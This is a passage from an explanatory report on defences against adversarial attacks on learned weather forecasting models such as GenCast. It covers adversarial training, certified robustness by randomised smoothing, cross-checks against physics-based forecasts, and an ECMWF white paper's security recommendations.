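Adversarial training has been tested on a smaller scale in wind-power forecasting. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, René Heinrich and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that forecasts Germany's total wind generation from weather maps. On a robustness scale from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), the network scored below 0.10 with ordinary training and above 0.46 with adversarial training. A second network, which forecasts the output of individual wind farms, scored above 0.78 without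 adversarial training.

The wind-power result makes adversarial training worth trying on a weather model, but predicting wind power is a much easier task. A network that converts wind into power does not have to simulate the atmosphere, and a small change in wind usually has a small, known effect on power. Neither Imgrund and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues hardened a global weather model and attacked it again, so the effect of adversarial training on their attacks is unknown.

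Even partly successful hardening could make attacks easier to detect. If a hardened model forced the attacker to double the perturbation from 4% to 8% of the background error, the extra variance would quadruple. In the idealised test on all 5.47 million values, the attack would then stand out by about 11 standard deviations instead of 2.6. More generally, Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers test robustness as well as accuracy.

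### Why guarantees are hard to obtain

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack will fail. Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, but Imgrund and colleagues note that certified models are not yet available for weather forecasting.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such a guarantee for image classifiers. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A forecaster could use it for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the wind over a city will exceed a threshold. If a share p of the noisy forecasts answers "no", the majority answer is certain to stay "no" for any perturbation with an l2 norm below

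s × Φ⁻¹(p),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution.

Suppose all 1,000 noisy forecasts answer "no". Allowing for chance, the forecaster can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which guarantees the answer against perturbations up to about 2.5s. The full GenCast budget allows 7% of the background error at each of 10.9 million values in the two input states, which gives an l2 norm of

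0.07 × √10,900,000 ≈ 230 background errors.

The noise would therefore have to be more than 90 times the background error, which would leave little of the real weather in the starting state.

If the attacker were restricted to smooth patterns with about 40,000 independent values, the perturbation's length would fall to 14 and the necessary noise to just under six times the background error, which is still too much for a useful forecast. However, the guarantee covers the worst possible response of any model, so an attack may fail even without it.

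### Comparing learned and physics-based forecasts

A centre could check its learned model against a physics-based one whenever the learned model forecasts extreme weather. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attack that removes a cyclone from the forecast wouldn't trigger this check. They also argue that a disagreement between the two models wouldn't prove an attack, because GenCast sometimes predicts extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based models.

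The first objection applies only if the centre waits for a warning before comparing the forecasts. Many centres still run physics-based forecasts every day, so they could compare them with the learned model's forecasts for every region, whether or not either shows a storm. Continuing to run the physics-based model gives up the savings from replacing it, but those centres currently pay for both.

Combining learned and physics-based forecasts in one ensemble protects better against hidden storms than against false ones. NOAA's hybrid ensemble, for example, has 31 forecasts of each kind. If an attack controlled all the learned forecasts and none of the others, the ensemble would give a 50% probability both to a false storm and to a hidden storm that every forecast would otherwise show. At that probability, most preparations for the real storm would still be justified, but many users would also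 prepare for the false one. Forecasters therefore need to see the learned and physics-based results separately as well as the combined probability.

A disagreement can be useful even if it doesn't prove an attack. If the two groups rarely differed this much on past dates, forecasters can lower their confidence and look for a cause, for example by running the learned model from another centre's analysis. A storm that appears from only one of two very similar starting states is suspicious, although real storms can also depend on small differences. Both analyses may also contain the same altered observations, in which case comparing them could miss the attack.

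The protection fails if the physics-based model starts from the same altered analysis and amplifies the same pattern, because both forecasts will then be wrong. Researchers have yet to test whether this happens. Mahendran and colleagues suggest combining several models, since a perturbation small enough to pass as noise may be unable to mislead all of them.

### What the ECMWF white paper recommends

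Mahendran and colleagues wrote their white paper at the technology company Eviden for ECMWF, as part of the European Union's Destination Earth programme. They review the GenCast attack and methods from other fields, but do not test any defence. Their views are not necessarily those of ECMWF.

They consider adversarial training questionable for weather models and warn that attackers could evade anomaly monitoring. They still recommend monitoring, because it limits what an attacker can do. Most of their advice is procedural. They recommend controlling access to the data, encrypting satellite data during processing, protecting the computing centres, and having a "red team" look for weaknesses before an attacker does. They also propose open communication about security and a voluntary code of conduct for meteorology that covers cybersecurity and human oversight.

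Publishing a model's weights and known weaknesses helps researchers correct errors but also makes white-box attacks easier. Most attacks would still require a security breach to alter the data, so Mahendran and colleagues do not conclude that centres should keep their models secret.

They also note that this kind of attack lacks standard benchmarks, so developers rely on red teams and penetration tests. For GenCast, developers could start with the public attack code and measure how much noise the attack needs before and after each change to the model.
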